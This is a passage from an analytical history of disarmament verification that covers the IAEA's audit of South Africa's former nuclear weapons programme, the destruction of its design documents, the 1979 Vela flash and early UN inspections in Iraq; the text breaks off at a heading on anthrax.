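The wording on the weapons was similar. The team's findings were "consistent with the declared scope of the nuclear weapons programme", and it had found no indication that any sensitive components remained intact. The IAEA was firmest about the HEU transfers, saying the audit indicated that all of the material had come back. It was vaguest about the unrecorded metal. Without records of what had gone out, it could say little more than that there was "no indication to suggest that substantial amounts of depleted or natural uranium" were unaccounted for.

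Stumpf describes the General Conference's response as a positive verdict after 21 months of checking. Cochran, whose article appeared the following year, thought only South Africa knew for certain whether the missing U-235 was in the depleted uranium or had been hidden. He urged the IAEA or the United States to take up South Africa's offer of a more accurate measurement. His figures predated the September report, so they did not reflect the team's later progress. But the IAEA had not published the numbers needed to answer him, and South Africa argued that revealing the size of a stockpile kept in one place would not help non-proliferation.

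### The LEU plant and the waste drums

The inspectors had not yet closed the semi-commercial plant's uranium balance. They had given it lower priority because the plant made only LEU. Cochran notes that the plant's configuration limited enrichment to less than 5%.

The inspectors resolved the discrepancy by 1995, more satisfactorily than they had resolved the pilot plant's. Von Baeckmann and colleagues describe how the team used the operating records to model the plant's work day by day, from start-up to the date of the initial report. For one period, the operators' records showed much more U-235 going into the depleted uranium store than the accounts did, because the accountants had entered assumed figures for the U-235 content. The inspectors sampled selected cylinders, and the measurements matched the operators' records. After South Africa corrected the accounts, along with several smaller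 errors, the discrepancy essentially disappeared.

In this case the missing U-235 really was in the depleted uranium, which is where the AEC had said the pilot plant's missing U-235 was. That makes the AEC's explanation for the pilot plant more believable, since the AEC kept both sets of records, but it doesn't prove it. In its published accounts, the IAEA credits a closer study of the pilot plant's records and mentions no new measurements of the old cylinders.

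Accounting for the waste took much longer. The AEC had thousands of drums on a hill at Pelindaba, holding used filters and other scrap contaminated with uranium at various enrichments. The team wanted at least a rough estimate of the uranium inside to close its balance. A proper random sample would have required inspectors to reach drums at the back of the last row, and Perricos remembers cobras and pythons among them. Kelley writes that it took until 2012 to characterize some of the HEU waste. He regards this as an accounting problem, not a sign that South Africa might revive the program. The IAEA nonetheless judged the HEU balance "consistent" in 1993, with the uncertainty in the waste included.

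### Had South Africa left HEU out of its first report?

Heinonen writes in his chapter for the Belfer Center that the IAEA could match the pilot plant's possible output to the declared amount in 1993 because it had counted "prior unreported HEUs" that had gone into the weapons. This seems to mean that South Africa had omitted the weapons' HEU from its initial report of October 1991 and that the inspectors added it after de Klerk's speech. If that is true, the initial report was seriously incomplete and South Africa violated its safeguards agreement.

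The other evidence contradicts that reading. The IAEA's audit found that the HEU from the weapons was already under safeguards when the agreement took effect, six weeks before the initial report. The 1993 conclusion compares the plant's possible output with the amounts "declared in the initial report", not with a revised total. Kelley writes that the initial report declared a large stock of HEU. Von Baeckmann and colleagues say the same, and add that the IAEA recognized the HEU could have come from an abandoned weapons program. Perricos recalls that the AEC presented the melted-down HEU as part of its initial inventory.

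Heinonen may have meant that South Africa had never reported this HEU to the IAEA before 1991, which is true. South Africa also later corrected its initial report, which Von Baeckmann and colleagues attribute to errors that inspectors or officials found and to better measurements, especially of uranium that workers had recovered while decontaminating plant components. Neither point means that South Africa left the HEU from seven bombs out of its report. On the evidence, it declared the material in 1991 and concealed what it had been for.

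### How much rested on cooperation

South Africa let the IAEA investigate its former weapons program under what Kelley describes as a simple voluntary agreement, with no mandate from the UN Security Council. The IAEA could not ask about foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs, but Kelley thinks neither restriction prevented the team from reaching its conclusions.

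The reconstruction of the HEU also depended on records that the AEC could have thrown away. By the dates Stumpf and Cochran give, the pilot plant produced HEU for about 115 months between 1978 and 1990, but only about 38 of those months fell within the five years before South Africa's safeguards agreement. If the AEC had followed the usual five-year rule for keeping records, the inspectors would have had no daily records for about two thirds of the plant's HEU production. They would have had to rely on the balance, which depended on the badly measured depleted uranium.

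Access to people and workshops helped the inspectors explain unexpected findings. At one firing site they found HEU where they had expected none, and they traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural uranium and HEU, where one had contaminated the other. In a state that refused to answer questions, the same finding could have gone unexplained for years and looked like evidence of a hidden program.

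Perricos thinks that openness makes inspectors more willing to accept the remaining uncertainties. This is reasonable, because a state that lets inspectors go anywhere at short notice takes a real risk if it is hiding something. But in 1992 South African officials had opened sites to the team while hiding what the sites had been for. Their openness was useful evidence of what the sites contained, but weaker evidence that they were telling everything they knew. By 1993 the government had admitted the program, so it had less to protect, and the inspectors could check officials' statements against the bomb parts and logbooks.

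In 1995 von Baeckmann and colleagues acknowledged that the IAEA's assessment carried some uncertainty, as is always the case when a large nuclear program comes under safeguards. The agency kept checking after 1993. South Africa had given it a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the old program, and until 2004 inspectors monitored the program's machine tools and presses, which had gone to other industries. In 2010 the agency concluded for the first time that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

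Other governments accepted that uncertainty and let South Africa keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under ordinary inspection. They did not trust Libya in the same way when it gave up its weapons program ten years later. Kelley notes that the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas from Libya. He adds that the IAEA does not make such choices, since its rules would let any state in compliance keep weapon-grade uranium.

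## The destruction of South Africa's weapon design documents

On 17 March 1993, de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the weapons program's documents. They finished on 23 March, having destroyed nearly all the technical papers, and he told Parliament about the bombs the next day.

Armscor had been destroying design documents since at least 1992. South African officials described the process at a workshop in Zimbabwe nine days after the speech. Collecting all the technical drawings took much longer than the rest of the work, according to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *PPNN Workshop, Zimbabwe, April 2-4, 1993* (1993). Garth Shelton, an international relations scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, estimated in the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Provides Cautionary Tale* that 12,000 documents were destroyed.

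The IAEA and Kelley between them describe what the inspectors could still find that April:

| Record or part | What remained |
|---|---|
| Weapon drawings and technical documents | Almost none |
| Software for the weapons' test equipment | None, according to South African officials |
| Gun barrels | Cut up and in storage |
| Tungsten-copper pieces that had surrounded the uranium | In storage |
| Build-history logbooks | Kept as evidence for outsiders |
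| Handwritten dismantling lists | Kept for the deliverable bombs, but none existed for the first device |
| HEU transfer records and enrichment plant logs | Kept |
| Records of natural and depleted uranium sent to Armscor | Never made |

De Klerk had appointed the physicist Wynand Mouton as independent auditor. According to the workshop summary, his instructions covered the destruction of all the program's hardware as well as the return of the HEU. Kelley writes that Mouton largely limited himself to the HEU, and seems to have done that job well. He did not oversee the haphazard destruction of the other parts, or the destruction of the technical documents. Kelley's timeline nonetheless has the auditor certifying the program's destruction on 23 March. The government therefore had no independent witness to the destruction of the documents, which nobody could check afterwards. It did have one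 for the uranium, which inspectors could also weigh themselves.

### Dangerous papers that were also evidence

Bomb drawings could save another state, or a terrorist group, years of work. Inspectors can also use them to work out how much uranium each bomb needed, and therefore how many bombs a given stock could have supplied. For example, 500 kg of highly enriched uranium is enough for nine bombs at 55 kg each, or twenty at 25 kg each. Without the drawings, inspectors have to get the amount per bomb from surviving parts or from the people who built the bombs.

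The government could have locked the drawings away instead. It was already keeping its HEU, which is harder to obtain than a gun-type design, in vaults under IAEA seals that inspectors checked at least once a month. But inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing what remains, whereas checking that a drawing is still in its vault would not reveal that someone had photographed it. The next government would also have inherited the vault, and the election that brought the ANC to power was about a year away.

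The old government was destroying many other papers at the time. The *TRC Final Report* of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, South Africa's official inquiry into apartheid-era abuses, records that an ANC body first proposed a halt to the destruction of state records in March 1992, but the Cabinet did not impose one until November 1995. The report concludes that the old government's Cabinet had sanctioned a coordinated effort to keep state secrets from the new democratic government.

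Kelley writes that the program's documents ranged from technical drawings to government policy. Fear of proliferation is a good reason to destroy weapon drawings. It is a poor reason to destroy policy papers, since a memo about why a government wanted the bomb doesn't help anyone build one. Without a public list of what officials destroyed, outsiders cannot tell how much of it was not dangerous.

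### The inspectors recommended destroying more

The IAEA's team shared the worry about proliferation. It recommended that South Africa completely destroy any remaining parts, photographs and drawings that could reveal the design of the uranium core or make the engineering easier for someone else. By "destruction" the IAEA team meant that at least one of these conditions held:

- nobody could measure or reproduce the part's critical dimensions
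- nobody could recognize what the part had been for
- restoring the part would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one

A part that nobody can measure or recognize is useless to both bomb makers and inspectors. The condition about cost is easier to meet and leaves more evidence. South Africa's cut-up gun barrels could not be reused, but Kelley thought they could still serve as models for a new program.

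The team also recommended that South Africa keep the archive records for three months, in case the inspectors needed anything clarified, and then destroy them too. That was probably long enough for the team, which made its last visit that August, but not for anyone who had questions later.

Kelley's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* ends with six lessons, the first of which is that nobody should destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analyzed. The team followed this lesson, at least for its own purposes, when it delayed for three months. De Klerk's order of 17 March went against it, because the IAEA did not yet officially know that there was anything to analyze.

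The three-month limit may be why one disagreement remains unresolved. According to the workshop summary, South Africa finished dismantling the bombs by early July 1991, before it joined the NPT. Kelley writes that Armscor removed the HEU in 1991 but kept the weapons otherwise intact until 1993, in case the government wanted to restart the program. Both accounts could be true if officials counted a bomb as dismantled once its uranium was out. The difference matters because a state with intact bomb casings and a large stock of HEU metal could have rebuilt its weapons fairly quickly.

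Armscor kept records for each device that, according to Kelley, included the dates of manufacture, maintenance and destruction. These should have settled the question, but if South Africa followed the IAEA's advice, they no longer exist.

### How the IAEA lost its own files

The inspectors' notes and photographs could have made up for some of this loss, but the IAEA did not keep them safe. According to Kelley, the agency resented that the UN and the United States had largely directed its inspections in Iraq, and it was determined to run the South African work alone. Diplomats from the inspectors' home countries encouraged them to share what they had learned. The inspectors instead gave everything to their team leader, and the agency locked it up in Vienna without giving copies to any member state.

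Offices then moved and staff retired. When people at the agency looked for the detailed records in 2004, they found almost none. Some turned up in 2008, and Kelley wrote in 2020 that a file clerk destroyed them in 2009. His later account differs only in its dates, placing the original loss in the late 1990s and the shredding of the rediscovered files in 2008.

The IAEA's published findings survive, but they are an eleven-page summary with short annexes. For many technical details of the weapons, the best source is now Kelley's memory, because he was often the only person who examined them. He cites other sources where he can, but he was writing 27 years after the visits, and on some points nobody can check his account. The IAEA had kept only one set of files, which protected the designs from leaks but left no backup.

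### Fighting for the papers that survived

Some of South Africa's papers survived. Verne Harris, an archivist who directed the South African History Archive, tried to find out what was left. In an article for ZNetwork, written while governments were urging Saddam Hussein to follow South Africa's example, he wrote that officials refused to release more, saying that all the key questions had been answered, that disclosure would encourage proliferation, and that most of the papers no longer existed.

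Harris rejected all three. He listed ten open questions, including whether foreign governments had knowingly supplied technology, whether Armscor had been preparing warheads for missiles, and whether fear of a black government with nuclear weapons had influenced the decision to disarm. He argued that none of the answers would help anyone build a bomb. He also reported that researchers had found traces of the program's documents in unlikely places. He wanted the government to explain what it had destroyed and to audit what remained.

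*Unveiling South Africa's Nuclear Past*, a 2004 article by Harris, Sello Hatang and Peter Liberman, discusses the South African History Archive's project to obtain the surviving papers. The collection, listed in the archive's *Nuclear Weapons History*, includes papers from the defense and foreign affairs departments and American intelligence material. The archive obtained a secret 1975 agreement on military ties with Israel, which included a clause keeping the agreement's existence secret (South African History Archive 2010).

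These papers probably survived because the destruction focused on Armscor. Kelley says the engineers who carried it out concentrated on mechanical parts and paid little attention to computer codes or to the records of the AEC, the only main organization in the program that Armscor did not control. Cabinet minutes also survived. The Wilson Center's *NPIHP Releases Largest Collection of Documents* announced a set of papers dating from the 1950s to the early 1990s.

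Some surviving documents are directly relevant to Harris's questions. *Main Points Arising from Luncheon on 14 November 1989* (Carter, 1989), a foreign affairs memo about a meeting with the AEC, records arguments about nuclear weapons and joining the NPT, and discusses what would follow if the ANC came to power. The government decided to end the program that month. The memo shows that officials were considering the prospect of an ANC government, but not how much weight de Klerk gave to that prospect.

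Other requests failed. In February 2016 the archive asked the state nuclear company for records of the decision to disarm, including de Klerk's 1990 dismantling order. The public log, the South African History Archive's *SAH-2016-NEC-0001* (2016), shows that the company refused in April, after the legal deadline. The log gives no reason for the refusal, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company still has the order.

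### Project Coast, which no inspector checked

South Africa also had a chemical and biological weapons program, Project Coast, led by a military doctor named Wouter Basson. The biological work violated a treaty that South Africa had ratified in 1975, whereas the nuclear program predated its membership of the NPT. The government ended the chemical work before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995. No international body verified that the chemical or biological work had ended.

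Harris pointed out that South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated Project Coast, the chemical and biological program, but not the nuclear program. South Africans could therefore hear public testimony about Project Coast, though no inspector had checked it. The IAEA's detailed findings on the bombs stayed in Vienna, and the agency later lost them.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the security services had run programs in 1991, 1992 and 1993 to destroy their records. Yet in 1997 the intelligence agency came across trunks of classified papers on chemical and biological warfare. The find helped investigators, but it also meant that secret documents had survived the destruction and that others might exist. Access remained difficult even after the commission finished its work. The Mail & Guardian reported that the intelligence agency was holding some of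 the commission's own records, which Harris had requested under the access to information law. The justice department said the agency had them for safekeeping.

Nobody outside the program compared what its laboratories had made with what they had destroyed, and claims that South Africa used biological weapons remain disputed. Inspectors would have struggled even with full cooperation, because a scientist who keeps one vial of bacteria can grow more later, whereas a missing kilogram of HEU leaves a gap in the uranium accounts.

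### Which questions the surviving records can answer

The nuclear records South Africa kept are strongest on how much HEU the country made and where that HEU went, and they can be used to test later accusations. South African History Online's *A book claims that SA's Nuclear weapons programme has continued since 1993* describes a 1995 book alleging that South Africa had built 24 devices instead of six, and that some had gone to Israel or could have reached right-wing extremists. President Nelson Mandela said there was no reason to believe the allegations.

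Eighteen more gun-type bombs would have needed about 990 kg of HEU, containing roughly 890 kg of U-235. Cochran estimated that all of South Africa's declared HEU contained only 660 kg of U-235. A gap big enough for 18 bombs should have shown up even in the poor uranium balance of early 1993, which had a standard error of 263 kg. Cochran put the actual gap below 105 kg.

The book also claimed that the program was far more sophisticated than de Klerk had admitted. This is harder to test with uranium accounts because implosion weapons, in which explosives squeeze the uranium from all sides, need less HEU. If the extra bombs had used 25 kg of U-235 each, the hidden total would have been 450 kg, and measurement errors could have reduced the apparent gap to 105 kg or less about one time in ten. The inspectors' separate estimate of the plant's maximum output made such a stock less likely.

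Inspectors could also judge the implosion work from the places where it happened. Advena, the laboratory Armscor had built for it near Circle, was still nearing completion when the government canceled the program. Kelley describes a test near Potchefstroom in which engineers set off explosives around an aluminum ball. Its dents would have shown whether the shock was even, but nobody ever found the ball. Engineers at this stage were unlikely to have built eighteen working implosion bombs in secret.

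The surviving records are much weaker evidence of what the designers knew and who else learned it. Kelley saw the implosion concepts, but most of the documents and the IAEA's field notes are gone, so nobody can now independently determine how far the calculations had progressed. Nor can anyone show that the government collected every copy of the drawings before destroying them. According to the workshop summary, about 1,000 people worked on the program over its lifetime, and the uranium accounts would not show whether an engineer had kept a set of drawings.

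## The 1979 flash and what South Africa's declaration left out

At about 00:53 Universal Time on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The United States had put the Vela satellites into orbit to detect nuclear explosions above ground, which a 1963 treaty bans and which produce a double flash visible from space. South Africa had been making highly enriched uranium since January 1978. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016), a collection of declassified American papers, quotes President Jimmy Carter's diary for that day. He thought the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

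If the flash came from a South African bomb, the history of the program that officials gave the inspectors in 1993 was false.

### Why a nuclear explosion flashes twice

A nuclear explosion in the air creates a fireball that grows and cools at the same time. The fireball brightens as it grows, then dims once the cooling outweighs the growth. The shock front around it hides the hotter gas inside until the front expands and cools enough to become transparent. Light then escapes from the interior, and the brightness rises to a second peak. Wright and De Geer's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017) reports that the second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99% of the energy. Natural events might imitate the brightness or the timing, but not both.

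The timing also gives a rough measure of the explosion's size. In Vela 6911's record, the light fell to its minimum after 5 milliseconds and peaked again at 53, which fits an explosion of 1 to 2 kilotons of TNT.

At first, other instruments provided little evidence of an explosion. Two other working Vela satellites and two other satellites with similar sensors detected nothing, although cloud covered much of the region and an explosion could have been outside their view. The US Air Force sampled the air in the Southern Hemisphere and found no debris. A report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. Vela 6911 could locate the flash only to within an area several thousand kilometers across.

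### The White House panel's case

In October 1979 Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at MIT, to decide whether the signal had a natural cause or was a false alarm. Their main reason to doubt a nuclear explosion came from the satellite's two light sensors, which sat about 30 cm apart. Both sensors have the same view of light from 110,000 km away, so whenever one returns to an earlier reading, the other should too. Their readings fit this pattern during the first pulse, as they had for twelve earlier nuclear explosions, but not during the second. That suggested a source close to the satellite, which each sensor would see differently.

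The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The Vela satellites had already recorded about a hundred unexplained signals, known as the "zoo", and the panel thought this was probably another. In May 1980 it reported that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion", without calculating a probability or insisting that a meteoroid was the cause. One member said the group had started at four to one in favor of an explosion and finished at four to one against.

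Many government specialists disagreed. Three scientists advising the CIA had concluded in October 1979 that the signals were consistent with an explosion of 1.5 to 2 kilotons. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote that he would bet two to one on a nuclear test. He then joined Ruina's panel and signed its report. Burr and Cohen could not find out why he changed his mind. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations".

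The government had a political reason to prefer a natural cause. Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and a confirmed Israeli test could have required him to impose sanctions on Israel. But this motive doesn't show that the panel got the physics wrong.

Wright and De Geer's better argument concerns the satellite's age. Vela 6911 was ten years old and more than two years past its design life. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault erased the second half of every record, so the satellite had not captured a complete nuclear explosion on both sensors for seven years. The panel's report did not mention this.

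The sensors normally subtracted sunlight reflected from the Earth and the satellite, but they stopped once a flash triggered them, so the rest of the record included background light. This usually began after about 100 milliseconds, and a Vela record of a French test in 1974 shows the two sensors' readings diverging at that point. In tests after the September flash, the background on Vela 6911 sometimes began to rise only 2 milliseconds after the trigger. If that happened on 22 September, it could explain the mismatch without a meteoroid, but nobody can show that it did.

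The meteoroid explanation also has serious problems. Only six of the satellite's 24 solar panels were placed so that an impact could throw debris straight into the sensors' view, and most debris from those six would have flown away from it. A 1980 contractor's study found that a single drifting particle could produce the signal, but called this "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason".

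Using 83 signals from the zoo, Wright and De Geer estimated a 0.017 probability that a signal would be both similarly faint and longer than 100 milliseconds. They then wrote that such a signal should occur once in 5,000, but a probability of 0.017 means about once in 59, so a collection of 83 should contain one or two. Their argument from the 1979 signal's shape is stronger, because no signal in the zoo had a first pulse that looked nuclear on both sensors.

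### Sound in the ocean and iodine in sheep

De Geer and Wright's second paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018), covers the other evidence. It relies partly on work by the US Naval Research Laboratory, where 75 specialists had studied recordings from underwater microphones. The laboratory's report, of about 300 pages, was still secret in 2018, so De Geer and Wright reconstructed its findings from a declassified letter by the laboratory's research director, Alan Berman.

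Three of these microphones near Ascension Island, in the Atlantic, picked up a sharp pulse at 02:43. The laboratory estimated that the sound had traveled about 10,000 km. At 1.5 km per second that takes 111 minutes, so the sound began at about 00:52, almost exactly when the satellite recorded the flash. The pulse was 25 decibels above the background, or about 300 times as strong. Berman compared it to the sound of French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The laboratory placed the source near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession about 2,200 km southeast of Cape Town.

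However, the sound reached Ascension from the south-southwest, while those islands lie to the southeast, only about 6,600 km away. De Geer and Wright think it bounced off an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands, while underwater mountains weakened the direct signal. That fits the timing, but the location then depends on choosing the right reflection.

Ruina's panel described the signals as weak and counted 176 above the background in 156 hours. At that rate, any given ten-minute window would contain a signal by chance about one time in six. The laboratory had searched 30 days on either side of the flash and found no other signal with the same characteristics. De Geer and Wright suspect that the panel and the laboratory were discussing different recording stations or different signals. Outsiders can't check this without the secret report.

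The evidence from sheep is easier to check. A nuclear explosion produces iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days and collects in the thyroid glands of grazing animals. Lester Van Middlesworth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, regularly tested thyroids from sheep slaughtered in Melbourne. American government researchers calculated that a cloud from the Prince Edward Islands would have crossed southeastern Australia on 26 September, when rain was falling on the sheep pastures there.

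Van Middlesworth measured the October sample on 12 November, when less than 2% of any iodine-131 from that rain would have remained. His detector recorded about 300 extra counts at the energy characteristic of iodine-131, over a background of about 4,400. He had to subtract a background measured separately, so the random error was about √(2 × 4,400), or 94 counts, and the excess was 3.2 times that. Chance alone would produce such a result roughly once in a thousand measurements. When he measured the samples again nine months later, the excess had gone, as expected if it came from iodine-131.

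Van Middlesworth at first thought he had seen no iodine, but he changed his mind after repeating the measurements in February 1980. He then put the excess at six times the random error. A Navy specialist put it at five times, and Harold Beck, a government radiation scientist who thought natural radon might be responsible, put it at one. In February 1981 all three agreed on 3.1 times.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a member of Ruina's panel, later dismissed the result because he had seen an unshielded detector in the laboratory. De Geer and Wright reply that he had confused it with the one used for the thyroids, which was shielded by four inches of lead. Their paper cites no other detection of fallout in the Southern Hemisphere to confirm the Australian one. Ditsong's *The Vela Incident*, a South African museum's account, reports that New Zealand's sheep contained no iodine-131.

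There was also weaker evidence. An aurora brightened over a Japanese station in Antarctica within seconds of the flash, and an instrument on Marion Island, one of the Prince Edward Islands, recorded fewer electrons in the upper atmosphere at about the same time. De Geer and Wright don't regard either as proof.

Together, the light, the sound and the iodine make a nuclear explosion more likely than a meteoroid. They come from independent instruments and agree on the time and the general region. But the researchers who examined the sound and the iodine already knew which date interested them, and the best evidence for the sound was still secret when De Geer and Wright wrote. *Remote detection of nuclear activities* (2018), the introduction to their second paper in *Science & Global Security*, called for governments to release all their records for a joint international review.

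### South Africa's denial

In October 1979 the South African government denied any knowledge of a nuclear test. Its foreign minister ridiculed the reports, and its embassy in Washington suggested that a Soviet nuclear submarine might have had an accident. American intelligence had already considered that explanation and concluded that a reactor accident would not have produced such a signal. The denials are weak evidence, because the government was hiding a weapons program at the time.

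Stumpf repeated the denial in 1995, after the program had become public. His first reason was that South African stations had measured no fallout, although in the 1960s they had detected fallout from Northern Hemisphere tests within two weeks. This is weak evidence if the explosion was near the Prince Edward Islands, because the prevailing winds there blow from the west and would have carried the debris away from South Africa.

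Stumpf also thought it unreasonable to credit South Africa with a "clean" bomb when its design was an untested gun-type device using uranium enriched to only about 80% U-235. Burr and Cohen report that American nuclear intelligence specialists likewise doubted that South Africa could have built a bomb with such a low yield. But the CIA's three advisers thought the explosion had probably been smaller than its designers intended. Albright estimated that the later South African bombs would have yielded 10 to 18 kilotons, so a 2-kiloton explosion could have been the partial failure of a larger bomb, which takes less skill to build than a small bomb that works.

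Stumpf's best argument is about timing. He says South Africa completed its first full-scale device in 1977 without any HEU, and built a second, smaller one in 1978. The smaller device was the first to receive HEU, in November 1979, two months after the flash. The November date depends on South African records, but a false date would also have had to match the enrichment plant's logs, which inspectors studied closely. His last point, that South Africa had signed the 1963 test ban, is weak. A government that broke the treaty would have had reason to keep quiet, and Israel had joined it too.

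### The evidence on Israel

Israel already had a nuclear weapons program in 1979 but was not known to have tested a bomb. Leonard Weiss, a former Senate staff specialist on nuclear proliferation, argues that Israel conducted the test, possibly with South African logistical help. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had done so. Stansfield Turner, then the CIA director, later told Cohen that he believed this too.

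Much of the direct evidence is secondhand. In February 1980 the CBS correspondent Dan Raviv reported that Israel had tested a bomb. He cited an Israeli book that the country's censors had banned, and later said that an Israeli politician had confirmed the story. An Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT gave Ruina information that seemed to point to an Israeli test, but American officials dismissed it. Burr and Cohen believe there was a test, but describe hard evidence of weapons cooperation between Israel and South Africa as scarce.

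The evidence that Israel and South Africa traded nuclear materials is firmer. South Africa sold Israel natural uranium, and South African sources later confirmed that Israel supplied a small amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a bomb's yield. The two governments also signed a secret military agreement in 1975.

In August 1977, after the discovery of the Kalahari test site, the United States asked Israel for full information about its nuclear dealings with South Africa. An Israeli official, speaking for Prime Minister Menachem Begin, replied that Israel had never cooperated with South Africa in developing nuclear weapons, but he avoided the rest of the question. The State Department worried that this answer did not rule out help with testing a device. Carter decided not to press further for the time being. Gerard Smith, his special representative on non-proliferation, warned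 that if awkward connections emerged later, it would be hard to explain why Washington had accepted so little.

### Which explanations would make the declaration false

South Africa's initial report listed only the nuclear material it held in September 1991, so it would not have included uranium used up in a 1979 explosion. If the flash was a South African test, that list would still be accurate, but the later account of the weapons program would be false.

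| What happened in 1979 | The 1991 list of nuclear material | The account of the weapons program | Could South Africa's HEU balance show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa tested its own bomb | True | False | Yes, if the errors were small enough |
| Israel tested alone | True | True | No |
| Israel tested its own bomb with South African help | True | False, because Stumpf denied any involvement | Only if South Africa supplied the HEU |
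| There was no nuclear explosion | True | True | No |

A South African bomb containing 55 kg of uranium at 80% U-235 would have used up 44 kg of U-235. The uranium balance of early 1993 had a standard error of 263 kg, too large to detect such a loss. The IAEA improved the balance but never published the figures that would show whether the improved version could detect it.

A better uranium balance would still not reveal an Israeli bomb. If Israel brought the bomb by ship and exploded it at sea, the material never entered South Africa's uranium accounts. Even if the bomb had passed through a South African port and officials had recorded it, the receipt and shipment entries would cancel out. The bomb might not have contained HEU at all, since American officials knew that Israel could produce plutonium.

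To find out whether South Africa helped, investigators would need evidence such as records of ship movements, the Navy's sound recordings, or testimony from Israelis and South Africans who were involved.

### The questions inspectors could not ask

The IAEA was in a poor position to look for such evidence. Under the voluntary agreement that Kelley describes, its inspectors could not ask about foreign suppliers, aircraft or missiles, and the AEC had withheld the shipping documents for its imported uranium.

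The missing documents mattered most for the uranium balance, because inspectors could not compare the AEC's import figures with a seller's. The inspectors also estimated separately how much HEU the plant could have made. This limited the risk from unrecorded imports, because the plant could not use more uranium than it had the capacity to enrich.

The inspectors had no similar way to check what South Africa had received from other countries or given to them. Safeguards agreements do not cover tritium, so South Africa did not have to include the tritium Israel had supplied in its initial report. By asking about missiles, the inspectors might have learned whether Armscor was working toward a smaller warhead and which country was helping. Kelley's view that the restrictions did no harm seems right for South Africa's own uranium and bombs, but the inspectors could not have investigated a joint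 test with Israel under the terms they had accepted.

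## Iraq's failure to prove its disarmament, 1991 to 2003

UN Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 made the Gulf War ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 km, and letting international inspectors supervise their destruction. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile work. The IAEA formed an Action Team, outside its normal safeguards department, for the nuclear work. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until both had finished.

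In the summer of 1991, Iraq destroyed a large part of its arsenal with no outsiders watching. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, gives the fullest account. Iraqi officials said they had kept some weapons for about two months after the UN's disarmament resolution because they believed the country's existence was at stake. In early July, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the arms industry, ordered his staff to destroy chemical and biological bombs, warheads, bulk agents and missiles. The officials said these items would only "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". They said they had also destroyed most of the records.

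Iraq broke the resolution by destroying the weapons without inspectors present, even though this reduced its stockpile. Inspectors then had to work out what had been there from craters, fragments and soil. UNSCOM watched Iraq destroy more than 2,000 filled aerial bombs and some 10,000 empty ones, so these were no longer in dispute. It could not confirm that Iraq had destroyed another 2,000 empty bombs on its own, or that a fire had destroyed 450 bombs filled with mustard gas.

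### Declarations that kept changing

Both sides expected a short process. UNSCOM thought 90 days might be enough, according to Kelley, who was a deputy leader of the Action Team. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. Within weeks inspectors had found undeclared facilities and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. In September 1991 they raided two office buildings before dawn and seized documents on the bomb program. Iraq then held them in a standoff in a parking lot for several days before letting them leave with the papers.

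The inspectors also destroyed evidence. They feared the Security Council might end the inspections early, so they broke up centrifuge parts and blew up buildings before anyone had studied them properly. The inspectors later asked what one of those buildings had been for, and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known, since they had blown it up.

Iraq admitted to chemical weapons and missiles in 1991 but denied having a biological program, and it disguised Al Hakam, its main biological plant, as a civilian factory. It kept up the denial until 1 July 1995, by which time UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence. It then admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment, admitted to biological bombs and warheads, and handed over boxes of research papers, plans and videotapes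 that it said had been stored at his chicken farm.

Iraq called its main reports "full, final and complete" declarations but had to replace them. Its figures for chemical rockets and shells changed several times between 1991 and 1997, as did the number of bombs it said it had filled with aflatoxin, a poison made by fungi. Correcting a declaration could also damage Iraq's credibility. In 1997 it told UNSCOM about 16 pieces of glass equipment bought for making chemical agents, and then declared 181 more. Inspectors supervised their destruction, but according to UNMOVIC the episode reduced UNSCOM's confidence in everything Iraq had said about such equipment.

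Kamel was the best-placed witness against Iraq, but he supported its central claim that it had disarmed. In August 1995 he told UN interviewers in Amman that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons. The UN kept the interview confidential, and the notes became public only a few weeks before the 2003 invasion. Inspectors could not question him again by then, because he had died within days of returning to Baghdad in February 1996.

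The IAEA (2003) reported that no nuclear disarmament issues remained unresolved as of December 1998. It had removed the known weapon-usable material, and tests of Iraq's rivers had shown no sign of secret plutonium production. Still, as the Arms Control Association notes, the agency said it could not be absolutely certain, since Iraq could have hidden material or equipment. A UN expert panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programs was gone but that important questions remained, mostly about chemical and biological weapons. The inspectors had withdrawn in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

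### Ten thousand liters of anthrax

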